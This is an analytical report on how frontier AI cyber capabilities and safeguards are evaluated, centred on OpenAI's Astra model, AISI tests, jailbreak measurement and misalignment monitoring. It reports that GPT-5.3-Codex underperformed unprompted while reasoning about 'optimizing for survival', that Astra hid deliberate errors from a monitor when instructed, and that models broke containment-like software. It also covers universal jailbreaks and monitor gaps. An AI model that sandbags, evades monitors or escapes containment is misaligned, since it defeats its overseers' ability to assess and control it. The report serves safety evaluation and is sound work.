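Six months later OpenAI faced the same uncertainty at the higher threshold. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had reached that conclusion the previous night, based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. It immediately tightened security and paused work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the finding was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The full finding followed on 1 September.

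The best-known evidence is Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and earns credit for each step towards taking control of the program. Astra got a perfect score even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

That score is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI concluded that contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, might have inflated the scores. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw OpenAI had given it, then took control using a different published flaw that it recalled. Even a perfect score on ExploitBench couldn't have established Critical by itself, because the test supplies the flaws and the first Critical condition requires a model to find unknown ones.

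OpenAI then built a replacement from 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. OpenAI reports that Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, while producing far less text. Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. These discoveries are arguably better evidence than the score, since a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

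Another internal test covered software similar to the tools that OpenAI uses to contain its own models. All but one of the flaws in that software were zero-days. Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets and Sol against 1. OpenAI says that its security doesn't depend on this software alone, because further layers of isolation surround it.

The strongest evidence came from deep dives. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with some common research tools, and told it to break in. Up to 64 subagents, or helper agents, could work on the problem. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI barred them from offering ideas or steering the research.

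Astra found several previously unknown flaws in the browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that this build lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system in less than 12 hours.

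These results also show why testers treat a score as a lower bound, because a browser test limited to one day would have recorded a failure. They raise the question of what "without human intervention" means in the Critical threshold. The experts gave Astra no technical help, but they noticed that it had attacked the wrong build and told it to try again on the right one. That was an intervention on a strict reading, but it easily fits OpenAI's looser paraphrase, that nobody guided each step.

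It is harder to show that Astra meets the threshold's requirement of "many" systems, because OpenAI's published deep dives cover only one browser and one operating system. The SAG may have seen more than OpenAI published. Astra's ability to defeat a well-defended target looks well established from the public evidence, but the conclusion that it can defeat many is partly an inference.

### Outside measurements

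Irregular ran its own tests on Astra before the release. In its FrontierCyber suite, a model must break into current software and devices that have no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and a modern phone, among other targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. But neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group, Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

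That last result is in tension with a threshold that refers to hardened systems. The two companies may use "hardened" differently. Irregular's browser test, for instance, ran with a main layer of protection switched off, while OpenAI's experts asked Astra to defeat an official release. Astra may also have had more time or more subagents in OpenAI's tests.

The failures Irregular recorded don't cancel the successes OpenAI recorded. Failing an easy test is informative and passing it isn't, but the reverse is true of a hard, realistic test. Once Astra had broken into the official release of a hardened browser, a failure against another target could show only that the ability had limits. Those limits matter because the threshold uses the word "many", and Irregular's results are a good reason to doubt that Astra could defeat most hardened systems.

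The Elite result is fairly weak evidence because the group has only seven challenges. Irregular sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, and the predictions don't match how hard the challenges are for models. Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges and 39% of the Hard ones. If Elite challenges were no harder than Hard ones, Astra would have had about a 3% chance of missing all seven. Elite challenges are therefore probably harder, but seven challenges are too few to estimate by how much.

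AISI gives the same tests to models from several companies. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as "a step up" on earlier models, with its largest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then reached a similar level. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, on average, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's suite, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

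Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold to compare the Mythos result with. OpenAI's ratings allow a rough comparison, though AISI doesn't design its tests around OpenAI's definitions. In August, OpenAI described the models before Astra, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview really are similar, OpenAI would probably have rated Mythos Preview High as well.

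AISI's simulations also share a weakness with OpenAI's Cyber Range. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete a long simulated attack on a company, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the simulated network had no active defences. The result supports the view that both models can plan and carry out a long operation, but it is little evidence of whether a security team would have caught them.

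The AISI results are perhaps most useful for showing the rate of change. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI wasn't sure whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Either way, the SAG may learn very little from a finding that one model is safely below a threshold about the model that follows a few months later.

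### Saturated tests and hidden ability

As models improve, they also saturate tests, which means the leading models score so highly that the test can't separate them. By September OpenAI had retired the capture-the-flag set and CVE-Bench, two of the three tests it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex, because models had saturated them. AISI's researchers have also found that the newest models are starting to exceed the limits of their evaluation framework.

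A saturated test can no longer rule out that a model has reached the threshold, because every new model passes it. Developers can write harder tests, as OpenAI did, and models are still far from perfect scores on some of them. On ExploitGym, which asks models to turn 869 known flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, Astra 42.4% and the older GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, which relays reporting by The Verge. But harder tests take longer to build and run, and a deep dive can cover only a few targets, so the decision depends more on a small number of demonstrations and on the people who interpret them.

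A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform on a test. This would most undermine a developer's conclusion that a model lacks a capability. Astra's Critical rating is fairly safe from this problem, because a model can't fake a working exploit against an official browser release. OpenAI's finding that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement is more vulnerable, because it depends on scores too low for a High rating, such as 78.05% on a test of finding bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments.

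Some evidence supports this concern. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal that would explain this. OpenAI reports that in some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its release.

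OpenAI tested whether it would notice if Astra sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. Staff told the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. They also told it to hide this from a monitor that read its reasoning. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. Because Astra was following instructions, these tests show that it can hide its ability when told to, but not whether it ever does so unprompted.

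A model that recognises it is being tested could also behave differently. The Insider reports that this still worries OpenAI, which tries to make its tests resemble real use.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can respond to sandbagging either by finding a way of testing that overcomes it or by using a cautious upper estimate of what the model could really do. The upper estimate works well for refusals, because staff can see them and count them as correct answers. It works badly for covert sandbagging, because staff can't tell deliberate mistakes from ordinary ones. To be safe, they would have to count every wrong answer as correct, which would give every model a perfect score.

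### How much room "holistic judgment" leaves

Because any score can mislead, the framework calls for the SAG to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This allowed OpenAI to discount Astra's contaminated score of 100% and give more weight to two long expert tests. A fixed score cutoff for Critical would have produced the same rating, but by relying on the contaminated score.

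The same freedom lets OpenAI combine results differently from case to case. In cyber, a model had to pass all three tests before OpenAI treated it as High. In biology, Astra passed three of four, and OpenAI thought two of the four might be saturated, but it still kept the model at High as a precaution. Both decisions are defensible, but the framework requires neither, because it doesn't specify how many indicative thresholds a model must cross or what the SAG should do when an outside evaluator's results support the opposite conclusion.

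A small difference in test scores can also decide whether a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High because it wasn't consistent enough, and CVE-Bench is the test OpenAI uses for consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on it and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which chance could easily produce. If the CVE-Bench result was decisive, that difference is why GPT-5.3-Codex needed High cyber safeguards and GPT-5.2-Codex didn't, though the improvement on Cyber Range was much larger and may have counted for more.

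OpenAI chose caution when it was unsure in the two cyber cases. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof, and restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before classifying it as Critical. Outsiders have more trouble checking a finding by the SAG that a model hasn't crossed a threshold. No safeguards report follows, so readers of the system card have only the scores and OpenAI's assurance that it tried hard enough to raise them.

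## Matching safeguards to the ways harm could happen

OpenAI begins work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a capability threshold, even if the SAG hasn't yet made a finding. Staff list the plausible routes to severe harm, match each with safeguards, and set a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. OpenAI calls the pass mark an *efficacy threshold*.

The ways harm could happen depend on the planned release as well as on the model. A model that can only explain an attack when it answers questions in a chat window can carry one out when it runs as an agent with tools and an internet connection.

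OpenAI's system card for Astra summarizes the safeguards report and gives three catastrophic scenarios. Attackers might develop a wormable exploit (one that spreads from machine to machine by itself) against widely used software, disrupt industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, or break into international financial systems at a cost of billions of dollars. The financial losses could fall well short of the hundreds of billions in the framework's definition of severe harm, so OpenAI seems to have planned for somewhat smaller disasters than the framework requires.

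OpenAI assesses these scenarios as whole campaigns, because a user can break a harmful task into steps that each look permissible and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. It also plans for attackers who take over a trusted customer's account and for harmful actions that Astra starts without any malicious user.

Staff then need an argument, which the framework calls a claim, for why each route is closed. The framework suggests three claims about malicious users and five about a misaligned model. OpenAI can treat the risk as sufficiently minimized when one or more claims adequately address each "plausible known" route. One claim can be enough for a route, so a developer could in principle rely on vetting alone for some routes. Because the test covers only known routes, a route that nobody has thought of gets no safeguard.

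### Claims about malicious users

The *robustness* claim is that malicious users can't get harmful help from the model. To support it, a developer can train the model to refuse, train it against known jailbreaks, or remove dangerous knowledge from its training data. The claim holds only if attackers with realistic amounts of time and money fail to get the help they need, even when they disguise their purpose. A universal jailbreak would disprove it. OpenAI suggests tracking how often expert testers succeed and how many jailbreaks turn up in actual use.

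Removing knowledge from a model is less promising in cybersecurity than in biology. A developer might delete material about a few dangerous viruses and leave most of the model's knowledge of biology intact, but a model needs largely the same knowledge to exploit a software flaw as to recognise and repair one.

A developer that relies on *usage monitoring* assumes the model will sometimes help with a harmful task, but claims that automated monitors and staff will stop the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. They must be fast as well as accurate, because closing a criminal's account doesn't recover a working exploit the criminal has already copied. Monitoring also fails if attackers can open new accounts faster than staff can link them to the old ones. Besides detection rates and response times, OpenAI suggests measuring how long it takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak.

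A developer that relies on *trust-based access* claims that the people who can use the model won't use it to cause severe harm. This requires the developer to choose trustworthy users, those users to remain trustworthy, and nobody else to gain access. A front company, a corrupt employee or a stolen password would each invalidate the claim, even if the model and its monitors worked as designed.

Trust is also the hardest of the three to measure. The only test OpenAI's framework suggests is to widen access gradually and watch for abuse. That would expose careless abusers, but a group that planned a single large attack could behave like an honest customer for months.

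### Claims about a misaligned model

OpenAI needs a safeguards report on misalignment when a model is rated High or Critical in any tracked area and can also carry out long sequences of actions unaided. The framework offers five claims for this report.

| Claim | What has to be true | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harmful task by itself | A test or incident in which it does |
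| Value alignment | The model avoids harmful actions in new situations without being told to | Deception, or good behaviour only when it recognises a test |
| Instruction alignment | The model follows even vague instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm | Escaping a container to finish a task, or instructions that leave a harmful option open |
| System oversight | Monitors or people notice harmful actions and stop them in time | Hidden reasoning, unmonitored products, or actions that finish before anyone responds |
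| System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need to cause the harm | A flaw in the sandbox, or a password left within the model's reach |

The Critical threshold for cyber describes a model that can attack hardened systems without human help. A developer can hardly claim that a model with that rating lacks autonomous capability, so OpenAI has to base its case for Astra on the other four claims.

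Instruction alignment and value alignment protect against different failures. A model that followed instructions perfectly would still help a thief who knew what to ask for, unless higher-priority developer instructions forbade it. A model with good values might refuse the thief, but it could also override a legitimate instruction that it wrongly judged harmful. OpenAI describes alignment as its primary means of preventing misaligned behaviour, and monitoring as a further layer in case alignment fails.

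System architecture is a weaker defence against a model that is good at hacking than against other models, because a sandbox is itself software and can be hacked. Astra had already broken into software similar to OpenAI's own containment tools. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. It relies most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it knows least about a model's alignment. Customers want agents that can read their files and run commands, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment after release.

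For system oversight, OpenAI added a misalignment monitor to the public version of Astra. It reads the model's actions and its chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before and between actions). If the monitor detects a serious problem, such as an agent copying private data without permission, it can pause or end the conversation.

The monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance, so OpenAI acknowledges that harm can occur before it intervenes. Some requests through OpenAI's API also carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the monitor can't join them into one sequence or pause the conversation automatically. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to write down incriminating information. This leaves less evidence for monitors that depend on that reasoning.

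OpenAI's targets for its internal monitoring are a rare published example of a pass mark for a safeguard. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

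Thirty minutes is fast enough to interrupt something like Astra's 29-hour attack on a browser, but it may be far too slow if an agent already has a working exploit and only needs to run it.

### Theft of the model

Most of these safeguards work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. Someone who stole the weights could therefore run it without the developer's classifiers, account checks or monitoring. The model would still have its trained refusals at first, but the thief could probably remove them with further training.

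OpenAI requires security controls as well as safeguards for models with High capability. Employees should have access only to what their jobs require, and more than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. Staff should watch for intrusions at all hours, and outside auditors should check the controls regularly. For Astra, OpenAI added encryption of saved copies of the model, stricter access controls, and limits on the data that can leave its networks. It also runs a programme to detect insider threats.

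Insiders may not need to steal anything to cause harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which lack the protections of public versions. A malicious employee could use such a model directly for an attack, or persuade a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government. To measure capability, OpenAI needs versions that almost never refuse, but these would also be the most useful to steal.

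Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch thinks it is impossible to judge how secure a company is from principles like OpenAI's. He has a point, since a small start-up and an intelligence agency could both promise to strictly limit access and encrypt their data. A more testable standard would specify the attacker, such as a criminal gang with $10 million or a state intelligence service with an agent on the company's staff, and require testers with comparable resources to try to copy the weights.

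### Attackers and defenders who ask for the same thing

In cybersecurity, developers can't simply have a model refuse every request that would help an attacker, because defenders sometimes need the same help. Suppose the maintainer of a web server receives a report of a flaw. To decide how urgent it is, the maintainer wants a *proof of concept*, a small program that shows whether someone could exploit the flaw. An attacker who has heard about the flaw wants the same program, and both might paste the same code into the model and ask the same question.

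OpenAI can't tell from the text of a request who is asking, so it has added safeguards that use other information. It says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since GPT-5.3-Codex. Its approach combines trained refusals, classifiers that check conversations as they happen, and later investigation by staff and automated systems, which can lead to a ban.

The classifiers work in two stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity or dangerous biology. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety compares the answer with a list of prohibited kinds of help and blocks it if necessary. This saves money because only a small share of ordinary conversations should need the slower model.

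With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added *activation classifiers*, which read the patterns inside a model, called activations, as it generates an answer. If a pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while another check decides whether the content is harmful, then blocks or resumes the answer. An attacker who disguises a request in innocent language may fool a classifier that reads only the words, but the model has to interpret the request to answer it, and its activations may reveal what the request means.

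For Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals and into detecting signs of abuse that appear only across several conversations. It also trained the model with a second, stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers higher risk. Under this boundary, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. If suspicious behaviour continues, OpenAI can suspend the account or cut off its access to advanced cyber capabilities. It can also prompt the user to apply for trusted access, which gives honest researchers a way to get the restrictions lifted.

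An account's history is better evidence of intent than any single request. For example, 300 attempts to link browser flaws into a full attack suggest harmful intent more strongly than one question about a browser flaw does. But a new account has no history, and a patient attacker can build up a harmless one, so a stricter boundary based on account history mainly catches people who have already attracted attention.

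### Trusted access through Daybreak

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of Daybreak, the company's trusted access programme for cyber. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer restrictions, for work such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red gives approved users models trained specifically for cybersecurity, which they can use to develop exploits and test systems with the owner's permission.

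Applicants must verify their identity, secure their accounts, accept limits on how they use the models, and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI also announced that individual Daybreak accounts would need hardware security keys from 1 September 2026, which means a stolen password alone would not be enough to get in.

The access tiers greatly affect what a user can do. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, the standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, and Astra with Blue access completed 92%. On red-teaming tasks, in which a security team imitates an attacker, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9% with Blue access.

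Blue access still excludes the most dangerous help. Astra with Blue access fully completed 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, which included requests for exploit chains and ways to bypass login systems. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the specialised model available through Red, had completed 95.0% of the same set in August.

Refusals provide very little protection against these requests from Red users, so OpenAI has to depend on vetting and monitoring. It acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards carry additional risks of misuse and misalignment. The August announcement says Blue removes the system-level guardrails that screen cyber requests, but the later system card says trusted access doesn't remove monitoring. Presumably OpenAI stops blocking many of these requests but still monitors users.

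### Anthropic's narrower release

Anthropic used trust-based access for a whole model when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Glasswing. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says that Anthropic had widened access to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June 2026. It also says that, in the meantime, a group on Discord, a chat service, had found the model's web address by using a contractor's access and guessing from Anthropic's naming conventions.

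If that account is accurate, the group used the model without deceiving anyone who vetted customers. The trust claim could therefore fail even if Anthropic had judged every approved organisation correctly, because access also depended on contractors and web addresses.

OpenAI instead released Astra broadly and restricted its most dangerous uses. This gives ordinary customers a strong general model, but it also lets far more people look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's approach with Mythos Preview exposes the model to fewer attackers but excludes nearly every legitimate user. Anthropic serves a wider market with its Fable models, which have safeguards, so it too now restricts access to some models and puts safeguards on others.

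Google also reserves its Flash Cyber model for vetted defenders. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* concludes that these three companies deliberately sell businesses off-the-shelf models that are somewhat less capable than the companies know their models can be.

### A small worked example

A hypothetical developer plans to release a model that can write a worm that attacks widely used server software. Ordinary customers will get a restricted version, and vetted security firms will get a more permissive one. The table lists three routes to a severe attack, with invented pass marks.

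| Route | Safeguards | Measure and pass mark | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang divides the work among 50 ordinary accounts | Refusals, and monitoring that links related accounts | Staff stop 95 of 100 simulated campaigns before a working exploit exists | Accounts with nothing visible in common |
| An employee of a vetted firm builds the worm for private profit | Vetting, limits on approved work, and monitoring | Reviewers notice 90 of 100 simulated unauthorised projects within a day | Criminal work that resembles the firm's normal business |
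| An agent on an authorised test attacks systems outside its scope | Alignment training, and a monitor that can pause the agent | The monitor stops 99 of 100 simulated breaches before damage occurs | Harmful actions that take only seconds |

The safeguards offer the least protection against a corrupt employee. The developer has turned off many refusals for the firm, and requiring a hardware key doesn't stop an employee who has one. Monitoring is also harder because the firm's honest staff write exploits as part of their job.

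The developer could narrow this gap by asking the firm to register each authorised target and blocking work on anything else. It could also require a second employee to approve the most dangerous tasks. Both measures would slow honest staff, and neither would help much if the target were common software that the firm had good reason to study.

The pass mark for this route is lower than for the others, which may be acceptable because far fewer people can attempt it. But the measure is also less reliable, since testers can simulate only the kinds of unauthorised project they think of, and a real employee would know which kinds the firm's reviewers rarely question.

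### The cost to legitimate defenders

Safeguards strict enough to stop attackers also block some defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

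False alarms are common even with an accurate classifier, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of legitimate requests. Then:

harmful requests flagged = 100 × 0.99 = 99

legitimate requests flagged = 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 9,999

Only about 1 flag in 100 is correct. If a second, more careful check upholds 95% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 94 harmful requests and 500 legitimate ones remain blocked. This is a great improvement, and a good reason to use two stages, but more than four in five blocked users would still be innocent. (These rates are invented, and among people who do security work for a living the burden would be much heavier than the average suggests.)

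Developers reply that vetted defenders can apply for fewer restrictions. The Daybreak results suggest that this works for many tasks once defenders are in the programme, although vetting hasn't always been enough. OpenAI reports that security researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3% of the advanced requests even for approved users. OpenAI trained that model's successor to refuse less. SpecterOps, a security company and early customer, says the newer model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its announcement, so it is a better guide to what the model can do for a skilled team than to what a typical user should expect.

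People outside these programmes can also benefit when a developer or its partners use the model to find and report flaws. A hospital, for example, can install the resulting updates without having access to the model. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws that could give an attacker greater control of a computer, all in one popular operating-system kernel, and that the company is working with partners and open-source developers to fix them.

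That still leaves out some defenders who need help with their own systems. A volunteer who maintains a small program may not want to submit identity documents for an afternoon's work. OpenAI is also restricting access in jurisdictions it considers high risk, which affects legitimate users there too. OpenAI says it will keep adjusting its safeguards and expand trusted access in stages.

It argues more broadly that defenders should get these abilities before attackers use similar ones at scale. This supports early access for vetted defenders, but delays in approving them reduce the benefit. If criminals can get an equally capable model elsewhere within a few months, a defender who spends those months waiting for approval will get little of the intended head start.

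## Testing safeguards and reading the results

Setting a pass mark, such as stopping 95 of 100 simulated campaigns, is easier than finding out whether a safeguard meets it. Testers have to invent the attacks, and real attackers will think of others.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers test their safeguards against misuse in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, against which attackers, and on what assumptions.
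2. List the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful help, some keep attackers from getting access at all, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, and have third parties collect or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards, and show the reasoning to outsiders for criticism.

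The first step affects how to read every later result. A safeguard that stops a curious teenager may fail against a gang that pays skilled people to attack it for a month. For Astra, OpenAI required that safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious actors from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from attacking hardened targets from start to finish. This requirement describes the harm fairly precisely, but OpenAI did not quantify "robustly", so it is unclear which test results would count as a failure.

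### Refusals of known jailbreaks

The simplest measure is the share of known jailbreaks that a model refuses. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, had written to jailbreak its older models. On the cyber prompts, Astra refused 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0% (53.9% to 64.1%), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

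The design of the test explains some of the gap between Sol and Astra. The attacker models wrote the prompts to beat earlier models, so OpenAI expected Sol to do badly. The effect is even clearer in biology, where Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk prompts and Astra refused 97.3%. Sol's score there mostly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts. Astra's scores are more informative because half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used to train it, so it can't have scored so well just by memorising attacks from training.

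The share of real attackers who would get harmful help from Astra could be much higher or much lower than the 8.5% measured on the test set. Most criminals can't write jailbreaks as good as the ones in the set, and attackers will also face classifiers and account bans, which OpenAI left out of this test. But the few who can write such jailbreaks will try many, keep the best, and perhaps sell it.

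OpenAI's second jailbreak test is closer to what a determined attacker would do. The attacker models read Astra's answers and change their approach over several turns. They get a limited number of attempts, and the model being tested passes only if it never gives harmful help. This scoring is stricter and more realistic, since a criminal needs to succeed only once. Astra again did better than earlier models.

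A refusal rate is also hard to interpret without the share of harmless requests the model allows, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, measured both. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra is therefore safer on this test, but it refuses nearly five times as many harmless requests.

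Astra did much better than Sol on jailbreaks, but not on cyber conversations taken from real use. On those conversations, OpenAI gave Astra an average safety score of 0.970 out of 1, slightly below Sol's 0.983, which had left little room for improvement.

### Expert hours to find a universal jailbreak

OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind. It aims to make them take a lot of time and resources to find, so a natural measure is how long experts need to find one.

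By this measure, safeguards have improved. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a case in which AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers could still get around the safeguards of every system they tested, at least in part.

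In its latest published attack on OpenAI's cyber safeguards, AISI targeted GPT-5.5. Digital Watch reported that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests to agents over several turns. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* puts the work at six hours. That much skilled labour might cost a few thousand dollars, which a well-funded criminal group could easily afford.

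Six hours may understate the difficulty for an ordinary attacker, who lacks the experience of AISI's professional testers and might take weeks or lose several accounts. But thousands of people can look for jailbreaks at the same time, and once one of them publishes a working jailbreak, others can use it without any expert work, so the figure may also overstate the difficulty.

For Astra, OpenAI hired four private firms to look for jailbreaks. It showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attack, which ordinary customers can't see. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to do prohibited work and left it capable enough to do that work well. None of the firms found a serious jailbreak, which is stronger evidence for the safeguards than if the firms had seen only what customers see.

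OpenAI did not say how many hours the firms spent, so their result is hard to compare with AISI's six hours. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that produced help with writing exploits, and the company says it added protections against them. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a graphics processor used for AI, counting only the computing power for the model under attack. An attacker would struggle to match that effort, though better search methods will reduce the computing needed.

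A more recent AISI test measured what models could do with their safeguards disabled. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. The result gives OpenAI more reason to need strong safeguards, but it is not evidence of how strong they are.

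### Classifiers, repairs and bounties

Developers measure classifiers by recall, the share of harmful requests they catch, and precision, the share of their flags that are correct. Precision depends heavily on what share of the requests are harmful. In the earlier example of false alarms, only about 1% of flags were correct because harmful requests were so rare. On a test set that is half harmful, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A precision figure therefore means little unless the developer also describes the test set.

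Recall is hard to measure in real use because nobody knows how many harmful requests a classifier misses. The classifier in that example would miss only one harmful request for every million requests it receives, so reviewers would have to read about a million unflagged requests to find one. Developers therefore measure recall on examples they have already labelled. OpenAI built its set from difficult cases in real traffic, conversations that its investigators had studied, and invented examples of behaviour it hadn't yet seen. This mixture is sensible, but it can't include a kind of abuse that has escaped both the classifiers and the investigators.

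The time it takes to fix a reported jailbreak matters because new ones will keep appearing. OpenAI has a team on call at all hours to fix them, and it tests new models against old jailbreaks. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes government testers reporting weaknesses and OpenAI staff quickly fixing them. However, the time to fix a jailbreak is counted only from when somebody reports it. If criminals find a jailbreak in March, a researcher reports it in June, and OpenAI fixes it within a day, the criminals have still had three months to use it.

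A fix also needs checking because it may block the reported attack but not a close variant. OpenAI tested Astra against systematic variations of known jailbreaks, and none produced a successful exploit on its benchmark. For GPT-5.5, a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying OpenAI's fix. The fix may have worked, but the latest independent result for GPT-5.5's safeguards is a successful attack.

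A developer can also offer a *bounty*, a cash reward for anyone who reports a jailbreak. AISI lists bounty platforms among the third parties that could supply evidence. A bounty attracts people with ideas that the developer's own testers don't have, but the number of reports is hard to interpret. If nobody claims a $10,000 reward, the safeguards may be strong, or skilled people may have had better-paid work. A gang that expects to make $1 million from a jailbreak has no reason to sell it for $10,000. Raising the reward until someone claims it would be more informative, because it would give a rough price for breaking the safeguards.

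These measures would be easier to compare if companies agreed on how to rate a jailbreak. OpenAI says it is working with others in the industry on a common rating system.

### What zero failures can prove

Suppose testers try 100 attacks and none gets through. The safeguard may still fail sometimes, and the testers may simply not have seen it happen. If each attack has a probability *p* of getting through, the probability that all 100 fail is (1 − *p*)^100. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that probability to 5%:

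(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A safeguard that gets through 100 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. A developer that wants to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

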